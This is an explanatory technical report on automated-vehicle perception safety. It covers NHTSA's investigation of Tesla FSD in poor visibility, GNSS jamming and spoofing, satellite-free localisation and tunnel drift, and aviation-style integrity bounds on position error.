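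The nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars have driven with FSD in glare or fog, or how often the detector gave a useful warning. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Human drivers crash in glare too, so a fair comparison would need crash rates for FSD and human drivers under the same conditions.

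Answers to many of the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) would help fill these gaps. The agency asks for monthly mileage by driving mode, and the distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to detect poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage.

NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed hazards and false alarms. It asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It also asks which updates reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused the system to miss more real hazards. A quieter alert is a common response to frequent false alarms, but Tesla has not made its reasons public.

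The request also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including a claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. This matters for the monitor because drivers who believe such a claim are less likely to watch for signs that the cameras are impaired.

Electrek focuses most on an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave NHTSA during the preliminary stage. NHTSA says the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and it wants the related messages and test records. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches situations that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title because the content is not public.

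Radar would plausibly have helped in the crashes where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, because radar is unaffected by glare and only slightly affected by fog and dust. The benefit is less certain for a pedestrian, who reflects radar more weakly than a vehicle does, or for a stationary vehicle, which older car radars often filter out to avoid false alarms.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Using raw camera data could preserve detail that ordinary image processing loses, unless the sensor itself is saturated. It would help much less against fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the camera. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the detector update or which cars had it.

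Most of Tesla's evidence is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the answers it had marked confidential permanently. Tesla argued that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that others could use them to smear its brand. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) seeks confidentiality for its data on eight incidents, also citing competitive harm. Such requests are common and may be justified for software details, but they prevent outside researchers from checking how well the detector works in glare and fog.

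NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) grants more time for some of the most important answers, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and false alarms. As of early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or an end to the investigation.

A monitor that uses the same cameras as the network can fail for the same reason the network does. Glare, for example, can hide both a vehicle and the evidence that the image is poor. NHTSA asks about the monitors' training data and classification thresholds, which suggests that the monitors are learned classifiers too. If so, a shortage of foggy images in Tesla's data could weaken both the network and its monitor.

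An average detection rate can hide this problem. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the network's misses in ordinary conditions but only 20% in glare. If 900 of 1,000 misses happen in ordinary conditions and 100 in glare, the monitor catches 87.5% overall. It fails to catch 45 misses in ordinary conditions and 80 in glare, so glare accounts for 64% of the uncaught misses but only 10% of all misses. Misses in glare also tend to last longer, which makes them more dangerous.

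A better monitor would use information that does not come from the camera image, such as the sun's calculated position. In fog, the car can compare the distance at which the camera first detects a road sign with the sign's position on a map. But the sun calculation causes false alarms on cloudy afternoons, and the sign check needs an accurate map and an accurate estimate of the car's position.

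## What does navigation without satellite positioning demand of learned perception?

A car can check its camera by comparing the road signs it sees with their positions on a map, but only if it knows where it is. An automated car also uses the map to look up lanes, speed limits and stop lines, and to tell whether it is still inside its operational design domain. On open roads, satellites provide much of the car's position information. In a tunnel or near a jammer, the car has to work out its position from its other sensors, so a perception error can affect everything it takes from the map.

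### How a car normally finds its position

Satellite positioning (GNSS) systems include the American GPS, the European Galileo and the Chinese BeiDou. A receiver calculates its position from its measured distances to several satellites. In Finland, the horizontal error with any of these three systems is mostly 1 to 3 m, and around 5 m on consumer devices, according to Traficom's *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland*. A motorway lane is about 3.5 m wide, so errors of this size often leave it unclear which lane the vehicle is in. Corrections from ground stations can reduce the error to a few centimetres.

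*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026) describes what different sources contribute in road tunnels and how each goes wrong. The main points for a car's own equipment are as follows.

| Source | What it contributes | How it goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites | Absolute position, speed and time | Blocked or reflected signals, interference |
| Inertial sensors | Acceleration and rate of turn, often hundreds of times a second | Small constant errors build up |
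| Wheel speed | Distance travelled | Wheel slip, worn tyres |
| Map | The position of lanes, walls and signs | Survey errors, changes to the road |

The car's software combines these sources in a loop. It predicts the new position from the last one using the inertial sensors and wheel speed, a method called dead reckoning. When a satellite position arrives, the software moves its prediction towards that position by an amount that depends on how uncertain each one is. Suppose dead reckoning puts the car at the 100 m mark with a typical error of 1 m, and the satellites put it at 103 m with a typical error of 2 m. The usual weighting gives dead reckoning four times as much influence, so the combined estimate is 100.6 m.

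Satellite positioning also helps the software detect gradual errors in the other sensors. If a tyre with a radius of 320 mm loses 3 mm of tread, the wheel turns about 1% more often per kilometre, and the car overestimates its distance by 1%. On an open road, the software can detect this error by comparing its distance estimate with satellite positions, and correct it. If the tyre loses pressure inside a long tunnel, the software has no satellite positions with which to correct the new error until the car comes out.

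### How satellite signals are lost or falsified

A tunnel blocks satellite signals completely. Tall buildings block some satellites and reflect the signals of others, which makes those satellites seem further away than they are.

Satellite positioning signals travel more than 20,000 km and arrive weaker than the background thermal noise, as *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) explains, so even a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. Jamming drowns out the signals, while spoofing sends imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position or time.

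Spoofing is usually harder to notice because the receiver still reports a position. *When GPS lies* (gov.pl, 2026), an article by a Polish state institute, describes car-sharing apps that showed cars in the sea or on Russian territory in 2025. A car can easily reject a jump like that because no car could travel that far in a second. But *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the Norwegian authorities that run an annual interference test, describes "coherent" spoofing, in which the fake signals continue the real ones with only a very slight shift. If an attacker then moved the false position away by half a metre per second, it would be 10 m off after 20 seconds without a sudden jump.

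Researchers have found GNSS interference on or near roads in several countries. *GNSS interference along a highway near an aircraft approach lane* (2025) reports that six receivers monitoring an Austrian motorway for five months recorded events that could endanger aviation. Ghafi, Lesjak and colleagues identified three moving sources in six hours of recording beside the A9 motorway near Graz (*Awareness of Interference in GNSS L1/E1 Band using an Outlier Detection Algorithm*). Moving sources on a motorway are probably jammers inside vehicles. According to *Jammertest*, people can buy such devices online, including ones that plug into a cigarette lighter socket, although using them is illegal in most countries.

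Interference is more common around the Baltic Sea. GPSPATRON's *GNSS Interference in the Baltic Sea* reports 84 hours of it at ground level in Gdynia over six months, about 2% of the time, mostly from jamming. GPSPATRON sells monitoring equipment, but it did the study with the local maritime university. A station on the Danish island of Bornholm recorded 30 incidents in 2026 up to early August, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 11 in 2024 (EUalive's *Denmark records record GPS disruptions, Russian attack planned?* (2026)). A journalist driving from Kashubia to Warsaw in Poland saw the car's position jump off the road into fields (Auto Świat's *Coraz częstsze problemy z GPS w Polsce. Specjaliści nie mają dobrych wieści*). Thieves in the United States have also used spoofing to steal goods from trucks, according to Ars Technica's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data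 center-bound cargo* (2026).

These figures show that a developer in northern Poland can't treat interference as rare, but they don't give the share of car journeys affected. Researchers tend to put monitors where they expect interference, and an incident at a fixed station may not reach a car a few streets away. For cars within range, the effect can be large. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that at the Norwegian test in 2024, a jammer of 1 to 1.6 W substantially degraded the accuracy of a receiver on a car's roof.

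### One fallback under two standards

Under ISO 21448, a tunnel can be a triggering condition, because a car that relies on satellites can't find its position there. Jamming and spoofing fall under the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

Some cases are hard to assign to a standard. A van driver who uses a jammer to hide from an employer's tracker also blocks the signal to the automated car in the next lane, though that car isn't the target. Interference from faulty equipment isn't an attack, so it seems to belong under ISO 21448.

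Attacks are worth analysing separately because their past frequency is a poor guide to the risk. A developer can count the tunnels on a map, measure their length and estimate how often cars drive through them, but an attacker can choose the place where a wrong position does the most harm.

However, the car often can't tell whether it has lost the signal to a tunnel or an attack, and it needs the same fallback for both. If one team handles tunnels and another handles attacks, each may assume that the other has tested the fallback. Testing only in tunnels would not be enough, because the car can anticipate a tunnel from its map, while jamming can begin without warning on a snow-covered road and last longer than the drive through any tunnel.

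### Three ways to replace the satellites

Visual odometry estimates how the car has moved from one camera image to the next. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a sign, and finds them again in the next image. It then calculates the movement that best explains how they shifted and adds this to the previous position. A neural network can find and match the points or estimate the movement directly. A single camera can't distinguish a short movement past nearby objects from a long one past distant objects, so the software also needs wheel speed, inertial sensors or a second camera. Lidar odometry similarly aligns each scan with earlier ones to estimate movement.

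Place recognition compares the current image with a database of images taken at known positions. A network condenses each image into a list of several thousand numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for images of the same place, even in different light or weather. The car takes the position of the closest match as its own. This works without a starting estimate, but the resulting position is coarse, and many standard tests count a match as correct if it is within 25 m of the true position.

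Map matching is more precise. The software shifts and rotates a lidar scan or camera image until its walls, kerbs and lane markings line up with those on a detailed map. Kurda, Steuernagel and colleagues (2025), in *Odyssey*, point out that these methods need a good initial guess. If the guess is poor, the software may settle on the wrong alignment.

A car can use place recognition to find its rough position, map matching to refine it, and odometry to track its movement in between. Each step depends on the one before, so a wrong place match can make the car align itself precisely with the wrong street.

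### Places that look alike or have changed

Place recognition is much less reliable at night. *AdaptVPR* (2026) gives results for four recent networks that searched the same database of 2.8 million images.

| Images to locate | Number of images | Correct place ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 1,000 | 89–93% |
| Night | 466 | 47–54% |
| View largely blocked, mainly by vehicles or crowds | 76 | 43–57% |

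The correct place was not among the top ten matches for 31 to 38% of the night images. These images also differ in viewpoint, so darkness may not explain the whole drop. A car would probably do better, because it has a sequence of images and usually needs to search only near its last known position. But if that position is wrong, the search may exclude the right place.

*AdaptVPR* then added 160,000 generated images to the training data, with changes such as darkness, snow and vehicles blocking the view. This raised the night results by only 1.7 to 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain on blocked views was 9.2 points, but this represents just seven images out of 76.

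Seasons cause a similar problem. The four networks correctly matched summer images of a Norwegian railway to winter images of the same line 73 to 85% of the time, with a tolerance of one frame. With a tolerance of ten frames, and winter images matched to summer ones, they were right 88 to 93% of the time, so many of the errors may have been near misses. The additional training images raised the one-frame result to between 81 and 90%. Images taken from a train always show the line from the same viewpoint, which makes the task easier than on a road. *One year in a forest* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the effects of seasons much less for lidar and radar than for cameras, so it is unclear whether lidar is less sensitive to them.

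Other errors occur because different places look alike. In *SAGE* (2025), most of the network's wrong first choices shared features such as road layout and building facades with the correct place. Multi-storey car parks are an extreme case, and *HuMemSLAM* (2026) uses one as a test because its floors resemble each other. A car that picks the wrong floor could have its horizontal position almost exactly right and still follow the wrong map.

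Roadworks cause a different kind of error in map matching. Suppose workers put up a long barrier 3 m in front of a tunnel wall, and the map shows only the wall. Software that aligns the barrier with the mapped wall will place the car 3 m, almost a full lane, too far to one side. The alignment may still look excellent because both surfaces are long, straight and flat.

### How a small error grows

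Odometry adds each movement to the previous position, so it keeps every earlier error. An error of 1% of the distance travelled amounts to 10 m at the end of a one-kilometre tunnel. How fast the error grows depends on whether it is random or systematic.

| Error | After 1 km | After 3 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each metre is wrong by about 1 cm, at random | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| Each metre is 1 cm too long | 10 m | 30 m |
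| The heading is wrong by 0.5° throughout | 8.7 m sideways | 26 m sideways |
| The heading error grows by 0.5° per kilometre | 4.4 m sideways | 39 m sideways |

Random errors partly cancel out, but a constant error does not. A test that reports only the size of the error per metre can't distinguish the first row from the second.

A network that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them in the next. With odometry, an error in one frame leaves the position wrong even if the next frame is processed perfectly, because each new movement is added to the previous position. Lane markings can limit the sideways error if the camera detects them, but plain lane lines don't show how far along the tunnel the car is. A car with a 10 m position error in that direction may look for an exit or a stop line in the wrong place.

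The error also gives no obvious sign, because each step is plausible and the path is smooth. Saad Saoud and colleagues warn that a smooth path can still be in the wrong lane. They argue that an occasional unnoticed jump between lanes can be worse than a larger average error that the car correctly allows for. A second perception channel may not help, because if the camera and lidar channels use the same wrong position to look up map data, their outputs can match and both be wrong.

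The disagreement may appear only at the tunnel exit, when the satellite signal returns. The first satellite position may itself be wrong, so if it differs from the car's own estimate by 10 m, the car's software has to determine which to use.

### Bare walls and moving traffic

Lidar has particular trouble in straight tunnels. The walls run parallel to the direction of travel, so the scan can look the same ten metres further on. *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) explains that matching scans then doesn't constrain the estimate of the car's movement along the tunnel. The lidar can still measure its distance from each wall very accurately, which may make the overall result look better than it is.

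Kurda and colleagues provide the best recent measurements for cars. They drove 12 routes three times each, 163 km in total, with a reference instrument accurate enough to check the results where satellite signals were missing. In car parks, the instrument drifted by only about 0.3 m over 450 m. They tested four methods, of which two used lidar alone, one added inertial sensors and one added map data. None relied on satellites to track the car's movement, so even the results from open roads show how fast the position estimate drifts without them.

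| Route | Drift as a share of distance |
| --- | --- |
| Indoor and underground car parks | 0.4–0.8% |
| Inner city | 0.5–0.8% |
| Country road | 0.7–1.3% |
| Motorway with a long tunnel | 0.6–2.9% |
| City tunnel, first run | 10–27% |
| City tunnel, second run | 0.7–15% |
| City tunnel, third run | 1.0–3.8% |

The ranges cover all four methods. The lack of a satellite signal did not by itself make a place difficult. Car parks gave some of the lowest drift, probably because they have walls and pillars on every side, though their similar floors are a problem for place recognition.

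In the first run through the city tunnel, all four methods failed while the car was accelerating in stop-and-go traffic. They aligned the scans with the surrounding vehicles instead of the walls. If those vehicles move at the same speed as the car, they stay in the same place in the scan, and the software estimates that the car is hardly moving. The method that added inertial sensors still drifted by 26%. Scan matching recovered after the tunnel, but odometry alone can't remove an error it has already added to the path.

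These methods match shapes and don't use neural networks. A network could recognise the vehicles and remove them from the scan, but in this tunnel that would leave mainly bare walls, which don't show how far the car has travelled. Wheel speed would probably have prevented the worst errors, since it shows that the car is moving even when everything around it is moving too. The results therefore show how scan matching can fail, but they don't measure how far a complete production car would drift.

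On the third run of the motorway route, two methods failed inside the tunnel, but their drift was only 2.6% and 2.9% because the score also covers the rest of the roughly 19 km drive.

Other sensors reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In *IMU-Preintegrated Radar Factors for Asynchronous Radar-LiDAR-Inertial SLAM* (2025), a system with lidar and inertial sensors made gross errors in a featureless tunnel. Adding a radar that measures speed directly helped a lot, but the position still drifted because speed errors also accumulate. *DGV-DLIVO* (2026) uses the camera specifically for the direction in which lidar gives no information, but it was tested in dam spillway tunnels, without road traffic. *Thermal-LiDAR Fusion for Robust Tunnel Localization in GNSS-Denied and Low-Visibility Conditions* (2025) combined lidar with a thermal camera in a simulated tunnel, and the estimated heading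 drifted significantly after about ten minutes. A car travels over 8 km in ten minutes at 50 km/h, but in a traffic jam it could spend that long in a much shorter tunnel.

A known route can also limit drift. *Route-Constrained Robust Fusion Estimation for MEMS/GNSS Integrated Navigation of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2026) tested this on a road vehicle in a long tunnel. The position estimated by dead reckoning gradually drifted off the planned route, while the estimate with a route constraint stayed close to it. But the study measured deviation from the route, which the constraint is designed to reduce. An estimate could score well on that measure and still place the car 50 m too far back along the route.

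### A drone that never has satellites

A drone in an underground mine must navigate without satellites for the whole flight. Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues say in *ASUMI Project* that the drone needs a safe response to failures such as a lost signal. They developed a safety case for one such response, an automatic return to the starting point.

*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) tests a simulated drone in a virtual mine built from laser scans. Its situation coverage grid has five yes-or-no factors: whether the drone has to turn a corner, whether there is an obstacle, whether the route passes near a wall, whether the mine is lit, and whether a person is present. These make 32 situations. The software picks situations at random, flies the drone and records any breach of two rules: the drone must never collide with anything, and it must slow down when it detects a person nearby. If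 every situation is equally likely, covering all 32 takes about 130 flights on average, so working through the grid in order would be quicker.

With the lights on and no obstacle or person present, the drone completed its route. In total darkness, its depth camera got it around a corner before it hit a bar. Proma and colleagues also introduced three faults to see whether the tests would catch them:

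- The drone detected people three seconds late and failed to slow down.
- It received a false collision report every 20 seconds and then hit a wall.
- A larger "goal threshold", apparently the distance at which a waypoint counts as reached, made it navigate wrongly and collide before the next waypoint.

The tests caught all three. The last fault is the most relevant to positioning, because the drone acts as if it has travelled further than it has. A car with a similar fault could turn for an exit 10 m too early.

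The study is a small demonstration. Three faults are limited evidence of what else the tests would catch, and one flight per situation is weak evidence that the situation is safe. None of the 32 situations varies the accuracy of the drone's position estimate. The full description of the mine also includes dust, moisture and other factors, which produce thousands of combinations, and Proma and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs to scale better.

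The grid works well for roads too. For a car, the factors could be satellite signals (present, missing or false), traffic (none, flowing or stop-and-go), walls (bare or detailed), the map (current or outdated) and light (good or poor). These give 72 situations, including the combination of missing satellite signals, bare walls and stop-and-go traffic in which all four methods failed in the city tunnel. As in the grid that Shahbeigi and colleagues proposed for camera defects, each situation could have its own requirement, such as a limit on the position error at the tunnel exit. Developers could also introduce faults, such as a measured wheel speed that is 1% too high, and check whether the car detects them.

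The drone's failsafe is harder to transfer to cars. A car can't turn around in a one-way tunnel, and stopping there puts it in the path of the traffic behind. A mine drone also never has to check whether a satellite position that has just returned is reliable, so tests for cars have to include the tunnel's entrance and exit as well as its interior.

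## How can position error be bounded without satellites?

A car in a tunnel doesn't know its true position, so it can't measure its position error. It can still calculate how large the error might be, and stop relying on its position estimate when that figure gets too large. Aviation engineers developed this approach for satellite receivers and call it integrity.

### Four terms from aviation

Zhu, Meurer and Günther (2022), in *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, explain how four terms fit together:

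- The alert limit is the largest position error that the task can tolerate.
- The protection level is a bound on the current error, which the vehicle keeps recalculating. It should hold except with a very small stated probability.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning.
- The time to alert is the longest acceptable delay before that warning. If a car's estimated position slides sideways by 0.25 m per second, the error passes half a metre in two seconds, so a warning after five seconds is too late.

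The vehicle doesn't know its true position error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. With an alert limit of 0.57 m, four cases can arise.

| True error | Protection level | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 m | 0.5 m | The car correctly uses its position |
| 0.2 m | 0.8 m | The car gives up a good position (false alarm) |
| 0.55 m | 0.5 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
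| 0.9 m | 0.5 m | The car relies on a dangerously wrong position |

A useful bound has to be tight as well as reliable. A developer could avoid the last case by making every protection level enormous, but the car could then never use its position.

Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* that a small average error does not by itself satisfy an integrity requirement. For example, a car's position estimate could be 2 m off in one particular tunnel and still have a small average error over the year if it is accurate to 5 cm everywhere else.

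### How much error a lane allows

Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, derived alert limits for American roads while working at Ford. On a straight road, the sideways margin is half the difference between the width of the lane and the width of the car. A curve reduces it, because a straight car takes up more of a curved lane. If the lane's inner edge has radius $a$ and its outer edge has radius $b$, the widest box of length $L$ that fits between them has the width

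$$\sqrt{b^2-\tfrac{1}{4}L^2}-a$$

The box has to hold the car plus its possible position error. A heading error uses up more of the margin, because it swings the ends of the car sideways.

| Largest passenger vehicle (2.1 m by 5.8 m) | Freeway | Local street |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane width | 3.6 m | 3.0 m |
| Margin on a straight road | 0.75 m | 0.45 m |
| Margin on a curve (radius 150 m or 20 m) | 0.72 m | 0.33 m |
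| Margin after a heading error of 1.5° or 0.5° | 0.57 m | 0.29 m |

Recalculating the figures from the published formulas gives the same results, except that Reid and colleagues' shortcut for heading error gives 0.28 m for local streets, while their full equation gives 0.29 m. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) repeats the limits of 0.72 and 0.33 m, but it builds on the same geometry, so it isn't an independent check. It also gives looser limits of 1.77 and 1.38 m for when the vehicle only needs to identify the correct lane.

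The limits assume that the car aims for the exact centre of the lane. Driving 0.20 m off centre leaves only 0.09 m of the limit on a local street. Reid and colleagues also left out the narrowest residential lanes, which are 2.7 m wide and have a margin of 0.30 m even when straight. A mid-size car has more room, with final limits of 0.72 m on freeways and 0.44 m on local streets. A car that can detect the lane markings can steer by them, so the limits matter most when the car depends on its map to locate the lane.

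By comparison, the vertical alert limit for an automatic aircraft landing is 5 m. For road vehicles, aviation's methods therefore have to work with a limit about nine times smaller on a freeway and 17 times smaller on a local street.

### How rarely the bound may fail

According to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), the permitted integrity risk should come from a hazard analysis. Reid and colleagues instead start from the safety record of American airliners, which corresponds to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile. They assume that one failure in 100 causes a fatal crash, and that the driving system may account for half of all failures. That allows the driving system 10⁻⁸ failures per mile, and they assign a tenth of these to localisation. At speeds of 10 to 85 mph, localisation may therefore fail between 10⁻⁸ and 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, and they adopt the stricter limit.

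They describe the goal as a hundredfold improvement in road safety, but the death rates they give for cars and airliners differ by a factor of 47. They also note that 10⁻⁸ per hour matches the ASIL D target in ISO 26262. The match is only numerical, because that target is for random hardware failures.

### From a typical error to a bound

Suppose a car's sideways errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the permitted risk is 10⁻⁷ for each position. An error of more than 5.33 standard deviations has that probability, so the protection level is 0.53 m. This is just within the freeway limit but far above the limit for local streets.

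Now suppose an outdated map adds an undetected constant error of 0.30 m. The protection level should then be about 0.83 m. If the car still uses 0.53 m, the true error will exceed the bound about 1% of the time, which is 100,000 times the permitted risk.

Rare large errors can do even more damage. In the last row of the table, one position in 1,000 comes from a distribution ten times as wide.

| Errors | Standard deviation | Protection level needed |
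| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.10 m | 0.53 m |
| Normal, plus a constant 0.30 m | 0.10 m | 0.83 m |
| Normal, but one in 1,000 is from a wider distribution | 0.105 m | 3.9 m |

The standard deviation barely changes between the first row and the last, but the protection level grows sevenfold. Reid and colleagues assumed a normal distribution when they calculated their accuracy targets, such as a freeway error of at most 0.20 m for 95% of positions, and they acknowledge that real errors may not follow one. A car can therefore meet the 95% target and still have a far higher integrity risk than intended.

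The permitted risk also depends on whether it is stated per position or per hour. At ten positions a second, a risk of 10⁻⁷ per position could mean a failure every 280 hours of driving, far more often than a risk of 10⁻⁸ per hour would allow. Both targets are hard to test. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets even the looser one requires 30 million independent positions without a failure.

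### How a receiver finds a faulty satellite

A satellite receiver solves for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four satellites are enough for a position, and any more provide a check. The receiver finds the position that best fits all the measured distances, then calculates the remaining disagreement. If one satellite's clock has jumped, making its distance 100 m too long, no position fits all the distances well. With at least six satellites, the receiver can find the faulty one by leaving out each in turn until the rest agree. This method is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

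RAIM can't detect a set of errors that fits another position perfectly. If every measured distance changes exactly as it would if the car had moved 10 m north, the distances still agree with one another and the calculated position is 10 m wrong. Coherent spoofing works in much the same way. For ordinary faults, RAIM relies on only a few satellites failing at once, each with a known probability. Decades of monitoring support those probabilities.

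The protection level then has to cover a fault that the check might miss. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, use this form of it:

$$\text{protection level} = g\lambda + k\sigma$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest disagreement a fault could cause while still having more than the permitted probability of escaping detection. The factor $g$ converts that disagreement into metres of position error for the most harmful fault considered. The term $k\sigma$ covers ordinary noise, like the 5.33 × 0.10 m in the example above.

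### Why the check is weaker for a camera

A camera can use hundreds of image features, such as the corners of signs and buildings, far more than the number of signals a satellite receiver uses. But the features share a lens, an exposure and a scene, so they provide less redundancy than their number suggests. Zhu, Meurer and Günther report that sometimes more than half of them are biased. If 60% of the features are wrong by the same amount, a check that keeps the majority will discard the good ones.

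Motion blur can create a second set of corners in the image, each displaced from the real one by a similar amount. Because these corners are consistent with each other, the estimated position is wrong but the residuals that would reveal the error are close to zero. Overexposure similarly shifts the apparent edges of objects.

Other faults have no close equivalent in satellite positioning. The software can match a feature to the wrong landmark, for instance when a wall has many identical windows. It can also settle on a wrong position if its starting guess is poor, as happened in a simulation by Zhu, Meurer and Günther even though all five features were perfectly measured and correctly matched. Lighting also affects each feature's error differently, so no single error distribution fits a whole image.

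Correlated errors also make averaging less effective, through the same design effect as for video frames. If the errors in every pair of features have a correlation of 0.25, averaging 100 features reduces error only about as much as averaging four with independent errors.

The table applies this to 100 features that each have a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.50 m.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the average | Protection level at 10⁻⁷ |
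| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 m | 0.27 m |
| 0.05 | 0.12 m | 0.65 m |
| 0.25 | 0.25 m | 1.35 m |

Averaging 100 features cuts the position error tenfold if their errors are independent, but only halves it if those errors have a correlation of 0.25. Adding more features hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave half the error. Software that assumes independence when the correlation is 0.25 will report a protection level of 0.27 m, which is good enough for a local street, but the true error will exceed that level about 29% of the time.

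Zhu, Meurer and Günther conclude that engineers can't use the satellite methods unchanged. They propose separate checks at each stage, such as one for sudden changes in overall brightness before the software extracts features. They leave out networks that estimate position directly from an image, because they found no tool that could guarantee the integrity of the result.

### A learned bound on the streets of Karlsruhe

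Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, trained a network to estimate the error in a car's supposed position, along with an uncertainty. The network compares a camera image with the view that a three-dimensional lidar map would give from that position.

They found that this uncertainty was too small, so they added a consistency test. The software moves the supposed position to 24 random places up to 1 m away in each direction and repeats the comparison from each. If the network is reliable, all 24 comparisons give the same true position. If the answers scatter, because the network is performing poorly or the street has repetitive features, the protection level grows. The software gives less weight to answers far from the rest.

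Gupta and Gao used 11,455 images from six KITTI drives for training and 4,441 images from a seventh for testing. They allowed the bound to fail 1% of the time.

| | Sideways | Along the road | Vertical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures using only the network's own uncertainty | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Failures with the full method | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Average gap between bound and true error | 0.49 m | 0.77 m | 0.38 m |
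| False alarm score (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The consistency test helped, since bounds based on the network's own uncertainty failed up to five times as often as permitted. The full method met its 1% target, and in many of the remaining failures the protection level was above the alert limit, so the car would have received a warning anyway. But the false alarm scores are high, as Gupta and Gao acknowledge. When they tried to lower the permitted risk below 1%, either the failure rate did not fall to match or the bounds and false alarms grew considerably. A risk of 1% is 100,000 times the 10⁻⁷ in the earlier example.

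The test streets were not in the training drives, but conditions were otherwise similar. The same project recorded all seven drives in and around one city. Each drive's map also came from lidar scans made on that drive, so it showed the same parked cars and roadworks as the images. The experiment therefore doesn't test the bound at night, in snow or with an outdated map, when the car would need it most.

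### A runway with four corners

Bruvik and colleagues come closest to the aviation method. In their design, a network finds known points on a runway, such as its four corners, and software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. They adapt RAIM by treating each point roughly like a satellite.

Four corners give eight image coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns. That leaves only two measurements for checking, so the bounds are very wide. At 1 km from the runway, the protection level along the flight path is over 400 m with four points, about 32 m with 20 points, and under 26 m with 30.

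Data from another instrument can also reduce the bound. At 2 km, with four points, the bound along the path is over 700 m. If inertial sensors supply the orientation, and it is exactly right, that bound falls below 140 m and the vertical bound falls to about 6 m. A car could benefit in the same way, since its inertial sensors and wheel speed also reduce what the camera has to determine alone.

The weak point in Bruvik and colleagues' method is the assumption that the network gets each corner badly wrong once in 10,000 images, independently of the others. They assume this rate because nobody has measured the real one for such networks. Two of the four corners would then fail together about six times in 100 million images, which is negligible beside the total risk budget of 10⁻⁵. With only four points, the method can't check for double faults. If low sun on a wet runway misled the network about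 two corners at once in one image in 50,000, those double faults alone would be twice the budget.

Nobody has yet tested these bounds on any network or under unfamiliar conditions. The experiment simulated the network's output by adding independent random noise of one pixel to the true corner positions. Bruvik and colleagues plan to use real runway images and measure how often networks misplace the points. Such data are scarce for the most demanding landings, so *PASS* (2026) presents a simulator for them, but its data would still need to be compared with real images.

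### Bounds without a normal distribution

Lidar can be used to bound position error without assuming a particular error distribution. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, assume only that the errors in each lidar point's distance and direction stay within fixed limits. Their software computes an ellipsoid containing every position consistent with those limits and uses it as the protection level. Where the scan gives too little information in some direction, such as along a bare tunnel, the software keeps the wider bound predicted from the inertial sensors.

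In their experiments with several mobile robots, the ellipsoid always contained the true position. This method has no trained network, so its reliability depends on whether the assumed limits hold on new surfaces and in new surroundings. The limits cover errors in measuring a point, but even with perfect measurements, the software can get the position wrong if it treats a moving lorry as a wall. The scan matching in the city tunnel failed this way.

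*Towards Robust LiDAR Localization* (2025) instead trains a network to estimate the uncertainty of lidar map matching, because the correct error model is hard to determine. The estimate could improve the $\sigma$ used to calculate the protection level, but it does not cover undetected faults.

Conformal prediction is another popular way to get an error bound from a trained network. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains the method. The developer runs the network on examples with known positions, sorts the errors by size, and sets the bound at a size that only a permitted share of them exceed. The method works for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the new images are statistically interchangeable with the examples.

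The method has two drawbacks for road vehicles. First, a threshold for a risk of 10⁻⁷ requires about ten million examples, and with 1,000 examples the lowest possible risk is about 0.1%. Second, the guarantee holds only on average. If a tenth of driving is at night, a 95% bound can hold 99% of the time by day and only 59% at night. *Adaptive Geodesic Conformal Prediction for Egocentric Camera Pose Estimation* (2026) addresses this second problem for head-worn cameras by adjusting the bound to each frame's predicted difficulty. This helps only if difficult frames are correctly predicted to be difficult.

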